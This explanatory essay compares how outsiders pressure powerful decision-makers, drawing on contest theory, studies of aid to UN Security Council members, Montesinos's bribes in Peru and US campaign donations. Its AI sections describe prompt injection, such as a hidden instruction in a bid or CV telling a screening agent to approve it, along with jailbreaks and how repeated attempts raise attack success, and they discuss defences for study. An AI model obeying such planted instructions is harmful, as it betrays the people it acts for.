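# Flattery, lobbying and adversarial pressure on powerful human officials and AI systems

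## Why valuable decisions attract pressure

People with the power to make or block decisions that others value attract flatterers, lobbyists and bribers. AI systems now have this kind of power when they screen job applicants, grant refunds or make payments, and outsiders try to manipulate them too. Economists have long modelled how much rivals will spend to win a favour from government, and computer security researchers measure how often attackers get past a defence. Two questions connect their work. The first is how pressure grows with what a decision-maker controls, and the second is whether a decision-maker that resisted pressure in testing will also resist people who are deliberately trying to influence it.

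A city that wants to hire a firm to repair its roads could have a procurement officer read the bids and pick the winner. It could also give the job to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as paying or sending email, as well as answering questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference text from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual design of an agent as a loop in which software prompts a language model, uses the output to choose and run a tool, and feeds the result into the next prompt. The city's agent would open each bid, score it and email the award.

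The winning firm will bill the city $10 million and keep $1 million as profit. The stakes are what an outsider gains if the decision goes their way, which here is the $1 million, since the rest goes on asphalt and wages. Pressure is the effort outsiders spend to change the decision, and one can measure it in money, time or number of attempts. The officer and the agent hold the same authority and the stakes are equal, but they differ in what a bidder can do to them.

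### The means of pressure

A bidder might begin with ingratiation, using flattery, feigned agreement and favours to win the officer's goodwill. Lobbying is the lawful use of access, information or donations to influence an official, so the bidder might ask for a meeting and bring a study of how long its asphalt lasts. Bribery is unlawful and involves offering money or another benefit in return for the contract. These methods can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a favour can have the same effect as a bribe even if the bidder doesn't openly ask for anything in return.

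Bidders try to influence the agent mainly through text. A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets an AI system to break its own rules. If the city lets bidders question the agent through a web page, a bidder who gets it to disclose a rival's sealed price has jailbroken it. Prompt injection is text that an AI system follows as an instruction although its author has no right to instruct it. The injection is direct when its author enters it as a user of the system, for instance while posing as city staff, and indirect when it is in a document or web page that the system reads, such as the bid itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a closely similar case in which a recruiter's system scores CVs and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it.

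People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. The software developer Simon Willison complained in 2024 that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The two can overlap because "jailbreak" refers to the outcome, a broken rule, while "prompt injection" refers to the method, an instruction from someone without the authority to give it.

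Injection works because a language model, David C explains, receives commands and data in one stream and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far. A well-built database keeps commands and data apart. Developers can lower the odds of a successful injection by training a model to give some text priority or by marking the untrusted parts, but David C doubts that they will ever remove the weakness entirely. The article recommends, as one design rule, that a model have no more power than a party while it processes that party's material. This rule is awkward to apply to the road contract, because an agent that chooses among bids has to read what bidders write, and no bidder has the right to award the contract. The city could let the agent score the bids and leave the award to an official, which would also return some of the pressure to a person.

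OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into acting against their employer's interest. It likens an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds and is lied to by some customers. Employers expect such a worker to be fooled sometimes, so they cap the refunds. The cap limits the loss from any one deception. It should also give fewer people a reason to try, because there is less to gain.

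### The outsider's calculation

An attempt pays when its chance of success times the stakes exceeds its cost, penalties included:

p × V > c + q × F

Here p is the chance that the attempt wins the decision, V the stakes, c the outlay, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Strictly, p should count only the increase over an honest bid's chance of winning. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the economics of such rivalries, gives a contender's payoff in the same form, as chance times prize minus cost.

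In a hypothetical example, a $50,000 bribe raises a bidder's chance of winning a contract by 30 percentage points but carries a 10% risk of a $2 million penalty. The expected cost, including the bribe, is $250,000. If the contract is worth $1 million to the bidder, the bribe brings in $300,000 on average and is worthwhile. If the contract is worth $500,000, the bribe brings in $150,000 on average and is not worthwhile, even though the officer is just as corruptible.

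Suppose a hidden passage in a bid, meant to sway the AI agent, costs $20 to write and works once in 200 tries. If nobody punishes failure, the passage is worth writing whenever the bidder stands to gain more than $4,000. Now add a 5% risk that the city finds it and bars the bidder from work worth $100,000. The expected penalty is $5,000, which raises the threshold to about $1 million. Cheap attacks are therefore a much greater worry when the attacker is anonymous or beyond the law's reach than when a named firm has signed the document.

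The calculation leaves out conscience, which stops many people from offering bribes that would be profitable. It also doesn't easily cover attackers who want amusement or a news story, because what they want has no market price.

### Tullock's contest model

A bidder also has to take the other bidders into account. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published what became the standard model of their rivalry. Corchón lists public contracts among the model's applications. Contenders for these contracts spend money to present their case, to influence the jury, or both.

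In the model, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Every rival chooses how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The contest resembles a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket. If a rival spends G while the others together spend R, its expected payoff is

V × G/(G + R) − G

An extra dollar raises the chance of winning by R/(G + R)², so the rival keeps adding dollars until V × R/(G + R)² has fallen to 1, the point at which the last dollar only just pays for itself. Since the rivals are equal, they all settle on the same G, and R equals (n − 1)G. Putting that into the condition gives each rival's spending:

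G = V(n − 1)/n²

With two rivals, each spends a quarter of V, which is $250,000 for the road contract. Each wins half the time and comes out $250,000 ahead on average. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. If one rival spends $250,000, the other's average gain falls to $225,000 if it cuts back to $150,000, and to about $215,000 if it goes up to $400,000. If the prize were ten times larger, each would spend ten times as much, or $2.5 million. With more rivals, each spends less but the total rises. Ten rivals each spend 9% of V, or 90% of it together.

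Corchón gives a more general version with two further quantities. One measures how strongly effort moves the odds. When it is zero, the decider ignores effort and nobody makes any, so even a very powerful official should attract little pressure if outsiders know that effort won't sway them. The other is the price of a unit of effort. If it halves, rivals buy twice as many units and spend the same amount in total. This matters when comparing people with AI systems, because attempts on an AI system can be very cheap, so there may be an enormous number of them even when total spending is modest.

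The proportional relationship between prize and spending assumes that the rivals are equal and that their odds of winning match their shares of total spending. Real cases may depart from both assumptions. If one bidder stands to gain $10 million and the other $1 million, Corchón's formula for unequal rivals predicts that the first will spend about $826,000 and the second about $83,000. Their combined spending is less than twice the $500,000 they would spend in total if each stood to gain $1 million, even though one bidder's stakes are ten times higher. The bidder with less to gain has little reason to spend heavily, so the other has little reason to outspend it by more.

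Other changes have the opposite effect. When firms can choose whether to enter, a larger prize attracts more of them. In Corchón's version with free entry, a prize worth four times what a firm could earn elsewhere attracts two contenders, and a prize worth a hundred times that amount attracts ten. This 25-fold increase in the prize raises total spending 45-fold. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) examines a contest in which the total cost of effort rises as the square of effort. There, a prize ten times as large attracts a hundred times as much spending.

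Corchón proves, under fairly general conditions, that equal rivals put in more effort when the prize is more valuable. How steeply effort rises has to be measured, and actual political spending is small relative to what is at stake. The cases have to show whether pressure follows authority at all and, if so, whether it grows in proportion to the stakes, faster or more slowly.

### Repeated attempts

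A bidder whose bribe the officer refuses may never get a second chance. Someone who attacks an AI system through a web page can often try again within seconds. If each try succeeds with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p, and n independent tries (n now counts tries, no longer rivals) all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.5%, a single try will almost certainly fail, but a hundred independent tries have a 39% chance of at least one success, and a thousand have a 99% chance. The first success takes 200 tries on average, which comes to $4,000 at $20 a try, the same threshold as in the outsider's calculation. A defence that halves p doubles the stakes it can withstand, which helps, but only modestly if the stakes have grown a hundredfold.

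The formula also explains why an attack success rate means little by itself. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which at least one attempt works, and more attempts raise the second figure but not necessarily the first. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a share of targets, where each target is one harmful request that the model should refuse. The paper adds that the result depends on how success is judged. One family of attacks scored 96% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second AI model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.

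Real attempts are not independent, which can make success over many tries more or less likely than independence would predict. One reason is that some requests succeed easily, and some officials give way easily, while others hardly ever do. The table compares two sets of targets with the same average chance of giving way, 0.5% per try. In the first, every target has that chance. In the second, half have a 1% chance and the other half never give way.

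| Tries per target | Broken, if all targets are alike | Broken, if half never give way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that, for both jailbreaks and mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt on a single target fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average success rate across many targets improves much more slowly, because some targets are harder than others. This probably partly explains the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred, whereas independent attempts on equally hard targets would have given 99%.

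Testing each target separately does not fully solve the problem. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried attacks 100 times on each of 159 harmful requests. They then used each request's observed success rate in the simple formula to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were almost always too low. When all 100 tries fail, the formula gives the request no chance of ever succeeding, although its true chance per try may be one in 500. Feng and colleagues cut the average error to under 2 points by estimating how vulnerability varies across the whole set of requests.

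Attackers learn from failed attempts, and defenders can too if someone is watching. An attacker who studies a refusal and rewrites the next message has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such attacks. David C expects attackers to need several rounds to refine an attack, and advises operators to log the AI system's failed actions because these may expose an attack early. The operator can then ban the user or fix the flaw. The procurement officer can remember who offered the money without a log, and can report them to the police.

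### Average reliability and the worst input

Suppose the city's agent misjudges one bid in 10,000 because of some odd turn of phrase. Random checks will show that it is 99.99% reliable, but a bidder who discovers the phrase can win with it every time until somebody notices. However many random checks the city runs, they will measure only the agent's average reliability and not its resistance to the worst input an opponent can find. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, and add that developers who improve one may weaken the other.

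Two ways of testing correspond roughly to these two properties. A fixed test uses a list of attacks chosen in advance. It is inexpensive and repeatable and allows fair comparison between systems, but a good result covers only the attacks on the list. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. Owners can invite such attackers through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, but the invited attackers still have a budget and a deadline. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and they observe that new defences often look very strong until an unforeseen type of attack defeats them.

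A long run of failed attacks can mislead for the same reason. Willison (2026) takes an AI assistant's resistance to 6,000 attempts as a sign that training against prompt injection has begun to work, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. That caution is justified because, even if all 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, a true success rate of one in 2,000 would produce a clean record about one time in 20. At that rate, 10,000 further attempts would almost certainly include a success. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that an attacker will find a better method.

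It is therefore hard to tell from test results alone whether a decision-maker will stay firm. Tests of human officials have this weakness too. An inspector who offers every officer the same cash bribe learns how officers respond to that offer, but a bidder with a year to prepare can find out which of them are in debt. The most useful cases compare the result of a fixed test with what happened when people with something to gain tried to influence the same decision-maker, or a very similar one.

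## Payments that followed the value of a vote: the UN Security Council and Peru

The most direct way to test whether pressure follows authority would be to give a decision-maker more authority, take it away again, and watch what outsiders do each time. Under the UN Security Council's rules, something close to this happens to ten countries at a time.

The Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action, and its decisions bind all UN members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on it permanently and can veto resolutions. The other ten members serve two-year terms, and five leave each year. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia will leave at the end of 2026, while Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia will stay for another year (UN Geneva, 2026). Temporary members have no veto, but a resolution needs nine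 votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes.

### Aid during a term

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, treated these seats as a natural experiment, a situation in which rules or luck change something for some countries and not for others, roughly as a researcher would in a trial. Regional groups nominate candidates and the UN General Assembly has to approve them by a two-thirds majority, so selection is not random, and regional powers such as Japan and Brazil serve more often than Laos or Paraguay. But members leave automatically when their term ends, because they cannot stand for immediate re-election, and what happens in the world during a term is largely luck. Countries start campaigning years ahead, so Cameroon and Angola could not have known that they would be on the Council when the United States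 was seeking support for its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Research on the US Congress lacks these advantages. Legislators whose districts depend on military spending are more likely to seek seats on defence committees, and they can keep those seats for many years. This makes it hard to tell whether a seat brought spending to the district or existing spending led the legislator to seek the seat.

The study covers developing countries. Its US figures combine economic and military aid, loans as well as grants, from 1946 to 2001, and provide 5,425 observations of one country in one year. Its figures for aid from UN agencies start in 1960. In simplified form, the main equation is

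ln(aid) = b × seat + country effect + year effect + regional trend + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "seat" equals 1 in years when the country is on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a country, such as a long alliance with Washington, so b measures how much its aid differs from its usual level while it holds a seat. A plain comparison of members with non-members gives b = 1.53, or more than four times as much US aid, partly because countries the United States already favoured were more likely to win seats. With the adjustments, b falls to 0.466. Since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a country's US aid was 59% higher during a term. Its UN aid was 8% higher.

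Neither average is very precise. If seats had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the 59% slightly more than one time in 20, and it could easily produce the 8%. The evidence is stronger when Kuziemko and Werker separate quiet years from busy ones by counting *New York Times* articles that mention both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the quietest third of years, but in the busiest third their US aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%. The United States gave the typical developing country on the Council an extra $16 million a year on average and an extra $45 million in a busy year. The pattern also holds when important years are defined by major diplomatic events instead, such as the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the first Gulf War.

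The estimated increase depends on how years without US aid are treated. Many countries had such years, and Kuziemko and Werker entered them as $1 because zero has no logarithm. Going from nothing to a few million dollars then counts as an enormous rise. When they left out the years without aid, the increase in busy years was about 40%, and members in quiet years received about 41% less than usual. It is therefore much clearer that aid rose with the importance of the year than how much it rose.

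Aid also varied with the timing of each term. The table converts the estimates into percentages above or below the aid the same country received in other years.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
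| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

Most of these figures are too imprecise to interpret individually, but together they show that US aid was clearly higher in the election year and the two years of service than in the three years on either side. In the period Kuziemko and Werker studied, the General Assembly elected members about three months before their terms began, so the increase started before a new member had cast a vote on the Council. UN aid probably fell more slowly because the UN figures record money paid out, whereas the US figures record money promised.

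### Visibility, selection and votes

Kuziemko and Werker call this bribery, although aid to a government is usually public and lawful. One of the two innocent explanations they consider is that a seat lets a poor country publicize its needs, and donors respond. In that case aid should have stayed high after the term, since the needs presumably remained. This argument is good but incomplete, because donors can lose interest as quickly as they gained it, and members are most visible in the years when the Council is in the news.

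In busy years, members received 63% more from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which has had an American director since 1947. If donors had simply become more aware of poverty, aid from the UN's food and refugee agencies should have risen too. Kuziemko and Werker found no clear increase from those agencies, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

The other innocent explanation is that some countries were becoming more influential anyway, and so won both a seat and more aid. If so, aid should have been rising before the election, but it was not. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, also looked for traits that predict who gets elected and found that only a large population did so reliably. Wealth, democracy and earlier US aid predicted very little. Since a country's population changes slowly, comparing each country with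 itself over time largely removes the effect of population. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, has since found that states that give more aid are more likely to win a seat. Money can therefore help a state gain authority as well as influence those who have it. This finding is less of a problem for the 2006 study, which excluded rich countries.

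*Foreign aid funnel?* tested the link between Council terms and extra aid differently, by moving the dates of countries' terms to create membership histories that could have happened but did not. If these invented terms had coincided with extra aid about as often as the real ones, the link would have looked like an artifact of the method. The test largely upheld the link.

The best evidence against the visibility explanation comes from how members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015 for *Bilateral or Multilateral?*. Temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42% more US aid than they otherwise would have, while those that broke with it even once received no measurable increase. The pattern was similar for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments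 in financial trouble and in which the United States has the largest share of votes. Loans to loyal members rose by about 51%, and loans to dissenters did not rise. A seat makes a dissenter just as visible as a loyal member, so visibility cannot easily explain the difference.

The aid may still have rewarded governments that would have voted the same way without it. Dreher and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing countries with similar voting records in the General Assembly. They still find the link, but acknowledge that something else could influence both votes and aid. Kuziemko and Werker did not try to show that aid changed votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it and sponsors usually sound out members before putting a resolution to a vote. The results are good evidence of pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure changed votes.

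Dreher and colleagues also find that the form of payment depended on the recipient. Friendly countries received aid directly from the United States, while less friendly ones received loans from the IMF and the World Bank, which American voters and opposition politicians find harder to trace to their own government. One of their examples is Ecuador, whose president, Rodrigo Borja, had reversed many of the country's pro-American policies. On the Council in 1991 and 1992, Ecuador supported the US position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. US aid to Ecuador fell during those years, but its World Bank loans rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, the year it was elected to the Council, and were $173 million in 1991. One hand-picked case proves little, but here Borja's earlier policies were a poor guide to how Ecuador would vote.

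Council members receive more than money. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, argue that members also gain the protection of powerful states and are less likely to be attacked as a result. Powerful states can also punish members for their votes. Yemen lost US aid after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Aid figures therefore probably understate the total effort to influence members.

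Temporary members have little power over whether a resolution passes, but their votes can still be worth paying for because governments also care about the margin. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation based on the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each permanent member has 19.6% of the power on the Council, and each temporary member has less than 0.2%. Any member can prevent a unanimous vote, however, and Dreher and colleagues cite a finding that unanimous resolutions raise American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

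### Effects on the recipient countries

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that over a two-year term and the two years after it, the economies of countries elected to the Security Council fell 3.5% behind those of countries not elected. The elected countries also became less democratic on average and restricted the press more, and the effects were strongest in countries that were not democracies to begin with. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith blame the extra aid, which lets leaders reward their supporters without raising taxes.

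Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, dispute that aid is the cause. They found that members whose aid did not rise also did badly. They suggest that a seat may instead make governments less afraid of international sanctions, or that the selection of members may be biased in some way that researchers have missed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) reply that the damage comes from "easy money" in general. A hidden selection bias would also weaken the studies of aid, but less severely, because it would have to explain why aid rises and falls with the dates of a term and with the importance of the year.

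More direct evidence of who benefits comes from Misum's *Trading Favors?* (2022), which summarises research on where World Bank projects went within 134 countries, 55 of which served on the Council between 1995 and 2014. When a country was not on the Council, regions dominated by the leader's own ethnic group received slightly fewer projects than other regions. During a term, those regions received more projects than in other years. The increase came mainly from the part of the bank that makes ordinary loans, and hardly at all from the part that gives grants and interest-free loans, which follows stricter rules. By limiting the bank's discretion, those rules seem to have made its money less useful as a payment.

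### Montesinos's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori and, between 1998 and 2000, paid judges, politicians and media owners to help Fujimori win a third term. He made many of them sign receipts or contracts and filmed them taking the cash, so that he could ruin anyone who turned against him. Researchers rarely have access to such records of bribery. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them, along with court testimony and press reports, to compare what he paid for different kinds of authority.

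| Recipients | Usual monthly payment | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million |

The figures for judges are the least reliable. Recorded payments come to about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido guessed the rest, for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size. They describe the typical payment to a television owner as about a hundred times the payment to a politician and somewhat more than a hundred times the payment to a judge. The ratio depends on the channel. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, a hundred times the $15,000 that went to the congressman Alberto Kouri. Channel 2 received $500,000, about 33 times as much as Kouri.

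The payments also bought different things. Kouri changed parties, while Channel 2 signed a contract that let Montesinos review every news programme before it aired and barred the channel from showing any candidate without his written approval. Besides cash, channels received government advertising and help with lawsuits and debts, and one judge on the national elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and his daughter's education in the United States. Montesinos also had secret films of people's sexual affairs, and someone under threat of blackmail may accept less money.

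### Power to block, or wealth

McMillan and Zoido infer from the prices that television was the strongest check on the government. Part of their argument is that the price of a bribe depended on how easily Montesinos could replace the person taking it. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos persuaded 12 opposition members to switch parties and paid five others to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. If one of the 12 had asked for a fortune, Montesinos could have gone to somebody else. Judges were also replaceable, because three votes out of five were enough in the Supreme Court, and in the lower courts he had some power to send a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because a single one could broadcast what the others had agreed to hide.

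Suppose that control of a country is worth $5 million a month to a briber who needs ten votes, and that 30 legislators would each sell theirs for $10,000. He pays about $100,000 in all, and a legislator who demands $1 million gets nothing because the briber can buy another vote instead. Now suppose that he also needs all three of the country's television channels. Any owner can ruin the plan by refusing, even if the other two have agreed, so each can demand a large share of the $5 million.

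On this account, the price of a bribe measures how much one person can block when the briber could pay someone else instead. It can be very low even in a powerful institution. No single member of Peru's Congress could have stopped Fujimori, although Congress as a whole could have. The monthly totals are a better guide to the cost of overcoming a whole institution, and television's total was roughly ten times the next largest.

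The rest of the argument is about stakes. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government has little reason to protest alone. Television informs millions of people at once and lets each of them know that the others have heard, which makes joint action possible. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if not, and J does the same for the judges. They argue that

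V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the judges has value only when combined with control of the media. These values are the paper's interpretation of the case and were not measured separately from the prices.

A simpler explanation is that television owners cost more to bribe because they were rich. Judges received roughly one and a half to four times their official salaries, which would hardly have interested the owner of a television company. McMillan and Zoido accept that wealth played a part but doubt that it explains everything, because the channels were heavily in debt, which reportedly made their owners more willing to sell. But debt can also raise the price of a bribe, since a small one won't save the company. The higher payment to the channel with the largest audience fits their account, but it also fits the simpler one if owners of larger channels are usually richer.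 Separating the two explanations would require more than data on thirteen or so judges and a handful of channels. It would require cases of poor people with great power to block a decision, or rich people with little.

This problem is smaller in the Security Council studies, because they compare the same country across a few years, during which its wealth changes little. Aid rises and falls with whether the country holds a seat and how important the Council's business is. The studies contain no record of an offer or an agreement, but the Peruvian receipts and films do. Together, the two cases make it fairly safe to conclude that outsiders pay more for a decision when it is worth more to them. They do not show whether payments grow in proportion to the stakes, as Tullock's contest model predicts for equal rivals, because neither case includes a dollar estimate of what the payer stood to gain.

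### Refusals

Montesinos's accounts list the people who accepted his payments, and less is known about those who refused. The best-known of these is Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2. In 1997 his channel reported on torture within the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a judge gave control to minority shareholders, who later sold their news coverage for $500,000 a month. Ivcher later told an American reporter that, six months before losing his citizenship, he had turned down $19 million, equal to 38 months of those payments, for a government veto over the channel's news.

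If Ivcher's account is right, the recorded price of Channel 2 covers only the people who were willing to sell, and not Ivcher, who resisted. His resistance protected the channel only briefly, because Montesinos could replace him as owner. But replacing him led to demonstrations in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

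Montesinos also left some of the press unbribed. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, though its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe. They also owned Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained the film of Montesinos paying Kouri, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Other channels soon showed it too, despite his threats, and the government collapsed. His payments reflected his own estimate of each outlet's power, which could be badly wrong, since he had paid nothing to the channel that did most to bring him down.

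Neither case shows how often pressure succeeds, because that requires a count of all the offers, including the ones that failed. When a country's aid stays flat during its Security Council term, its government may have refused a deal, or nobody may have proposed one. Similarly, some of the 52 opposition members of Peru's Congress whom Montesinos did not buy may have turned him down, but he needed only ten votes and may never have approached the rest.

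## Donations to legislators who control committees

Montesinos had to hide his payments, but in the United States, companies that want something from legislators can openly support their election campaigns. Candidates have to report what they receive, so researchers can track how donations change as thousands of legislators gain and lose authority.

Companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress. Instead, their political action committees (PACs) collect voluntary donations, almost entirely from the companies' managers, and pass them on (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003, *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*). Some states let companies give directly to candidates for state office.

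American legislatures divide their work among committees by field, such as insurance or energy. A bill normally goes to a committee before the whole chamber votes on it, and the committee can rewrite it or let it die. The chair has a large say in which bills move forward. An insurer that is content with the present law may need only a chair who delays the bills that would change it. A similar power to block may explain why Peru's television owners cost so much to bribe. Some legislators have authority over every field. Members of a Rules committee set the terms on which the chamber debates a bill, including whether anyone may amend it. In many chambers, the presiding officer, or Speaker, appoints the committees' chairs and members.

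### Members forced off committees

Legislators choose which committees to seek, so donors may give to a committee's members for reasons other than their seats. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) address this problem by studying legislators who lose committee seats involuntarily. When a party loses many seats in Congress, it also loses places on committees, more on some than on others, and some of its remaining members are forced off, which Powell and Grimmer call exile. An exiled member has the same opinions as before and still votes in Congress, but has lost the authority that came with the committee seat.

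According to Powell's 2014 summary of the study, PACs from the industries a committee regulates gave less to its exiled members and directed their money to its new members, who came from the opposite party. A donor rewarding a set of beliefs would be unlikely to do that. Partisan groups, which care more about who wins elections, gave more to the exiles, so the exiles had not become less attractive to every donor. Business donations followed much the same pattern as US aid to members of the Security Council, which fell when their terms ended.

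### What a post is worth to donors

Congress has few leaders and they often stay for years, so it offers few changes to study. The states have 99 legislative chambers between them. Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, assembled 45,639 observations, each of one state legislator in one session, from 1988 to 2012, and added up what firms and industry groups gave to each legislator's own campaign. In simplified form, the main equation is

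share = a × leader + b × chair + c × majority + legislator effect + chamber-and-year effect + error

"Share" is the legislator's percentage of all industry donations in the chamber. The next three terms equal 1 when the legislator is a party leader, chairs a committee or belongs to the majority party, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The last two effects work like those in the Security Council equation, so a and b measure how much a legislator's share rises when they gain a post. The average share is 1.34%.

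| Change in position | Added share of industry donations |
|---|---|
| Joins the majority party | 0.13 points |
| Becomes a committee chair | 0.17 points |
| Becomes a party leader | 0.87 points |
| Becomes Speaker or presiding officer | 1.75 points |
| Becomes chair of the committee that regulates the donor's industry | 0.94 points of that industry's donations |

A new party leader received about 46% more money from industry, and a new chair about 21% more. The figure for chairs is modest because it combines donors who need the chair's help with donors who do not. Energy, transport, finance and health care firms gave heavily to the chairs who regulated them, but gave other chairs a much smaller increase, if any. Defence contractors, whose business depends on the federal government, barely increased their donations to new state leaders.

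Fouirnaies also compared Speakers with different formal powers, such as control over committee seats and staff. Becoming Speaker added about 1.4 points in the chambers where the office was weakest and 2.6 points where it was strongest. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20, and states that give their Speakers more power may differ in other ways too. Still, this is one of the few comparisons in the research that show donations rising with the degree of a legislator's authority.

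Raising money can also help members gain authority. Powell, in *Money and Internal Influence in Congress*, finds that members who raise more money are more likely to rise to committee and party leadership. A skilled fundraiser who becomes a chair might therefore have collected more even without the post. That would not easily explain why the extra money came mainly from the industry that the new chair regulated, since a skilled fundraiser should raise more from donors of every kind.

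### Courting the people who hand out seats

If a committee seat is valuable, the goodwill of whoever assigns it is valuable too. *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) used state committee lists from 1988 to 2014 to test whether donors act on this.

Fouirnaies and Hall began with ordinary committee members, who received nearly four times as much from the industries their committees oversaw as other legislators did. Most of that gap existed before the members joined. When the same legislators were compared before and after joining, the increase was about 25%. The increase varied greatly by industry. Donations from insurers to new members of insurance committees rose about two and a half times, while defence firms gave nothing extra to new members of the corresponding committees.

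A seat on the Rules committee increased donations from interest groups in general by at least a quarter, although the committee does not oversee a particular industry. Seats on the main budget committees brought little or no increase. Fouirnaies found that chairing one of these, Ways and Means, brought a large increase, so donors may value only the chair's goodwill on budget matters.

Donations to legislators more than doubled when they took over a post that assigned committee seats. Such posts usually come with other powers, but some states have moved the power to assign seats. In Connecticut's Senate, for example, it passed from the President Pro Tempore to a separate committee in 2006. Fouirnaies and Hall used such differences in the rules to estimate that the power to assign seats by itself raised donations by about 50%. A stricter test used 17 cases in which a leader kept the same post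 but gained or lost this power. Donations moved in the expected direction, but chance alone could produce a result that strong nearly one time in five.

In states that limited how long legislators could serve, donors stopped courting the people who assigned committee seats but kept giving to committee members. A favour from someone who assigns seats takes longer to benefit a donor, because the new committee member must first do something useful for that donor.

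### The Tullock paradox

These studies compare legislators with one another, so they do not show whether total donations are large or small relative to what is at stake. The evidence goes against the idea that donations rise in proportion to the stakes. In 1972, Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. In the contest model he published eight years later, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize.

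Ansolabehere and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2000 elections. The donations below include money from an industry's employees as well as its PACs.

| Industry | Donations in 2000 | Government money it received or could receive | Donations as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
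| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | 2% |

Even if defence contractors kept only 10% of the contract money as profit, their donations would equal 0.1% of that profit. Donations as a share of government money also vary widely between industries. Oil and gas donors gave two and a half times as much as defence donors, for subsidies about one-eightieth the size of the defence contracts. The comparison is rough because oil companies also care about taxes and drilling rules, which the table leaves out.

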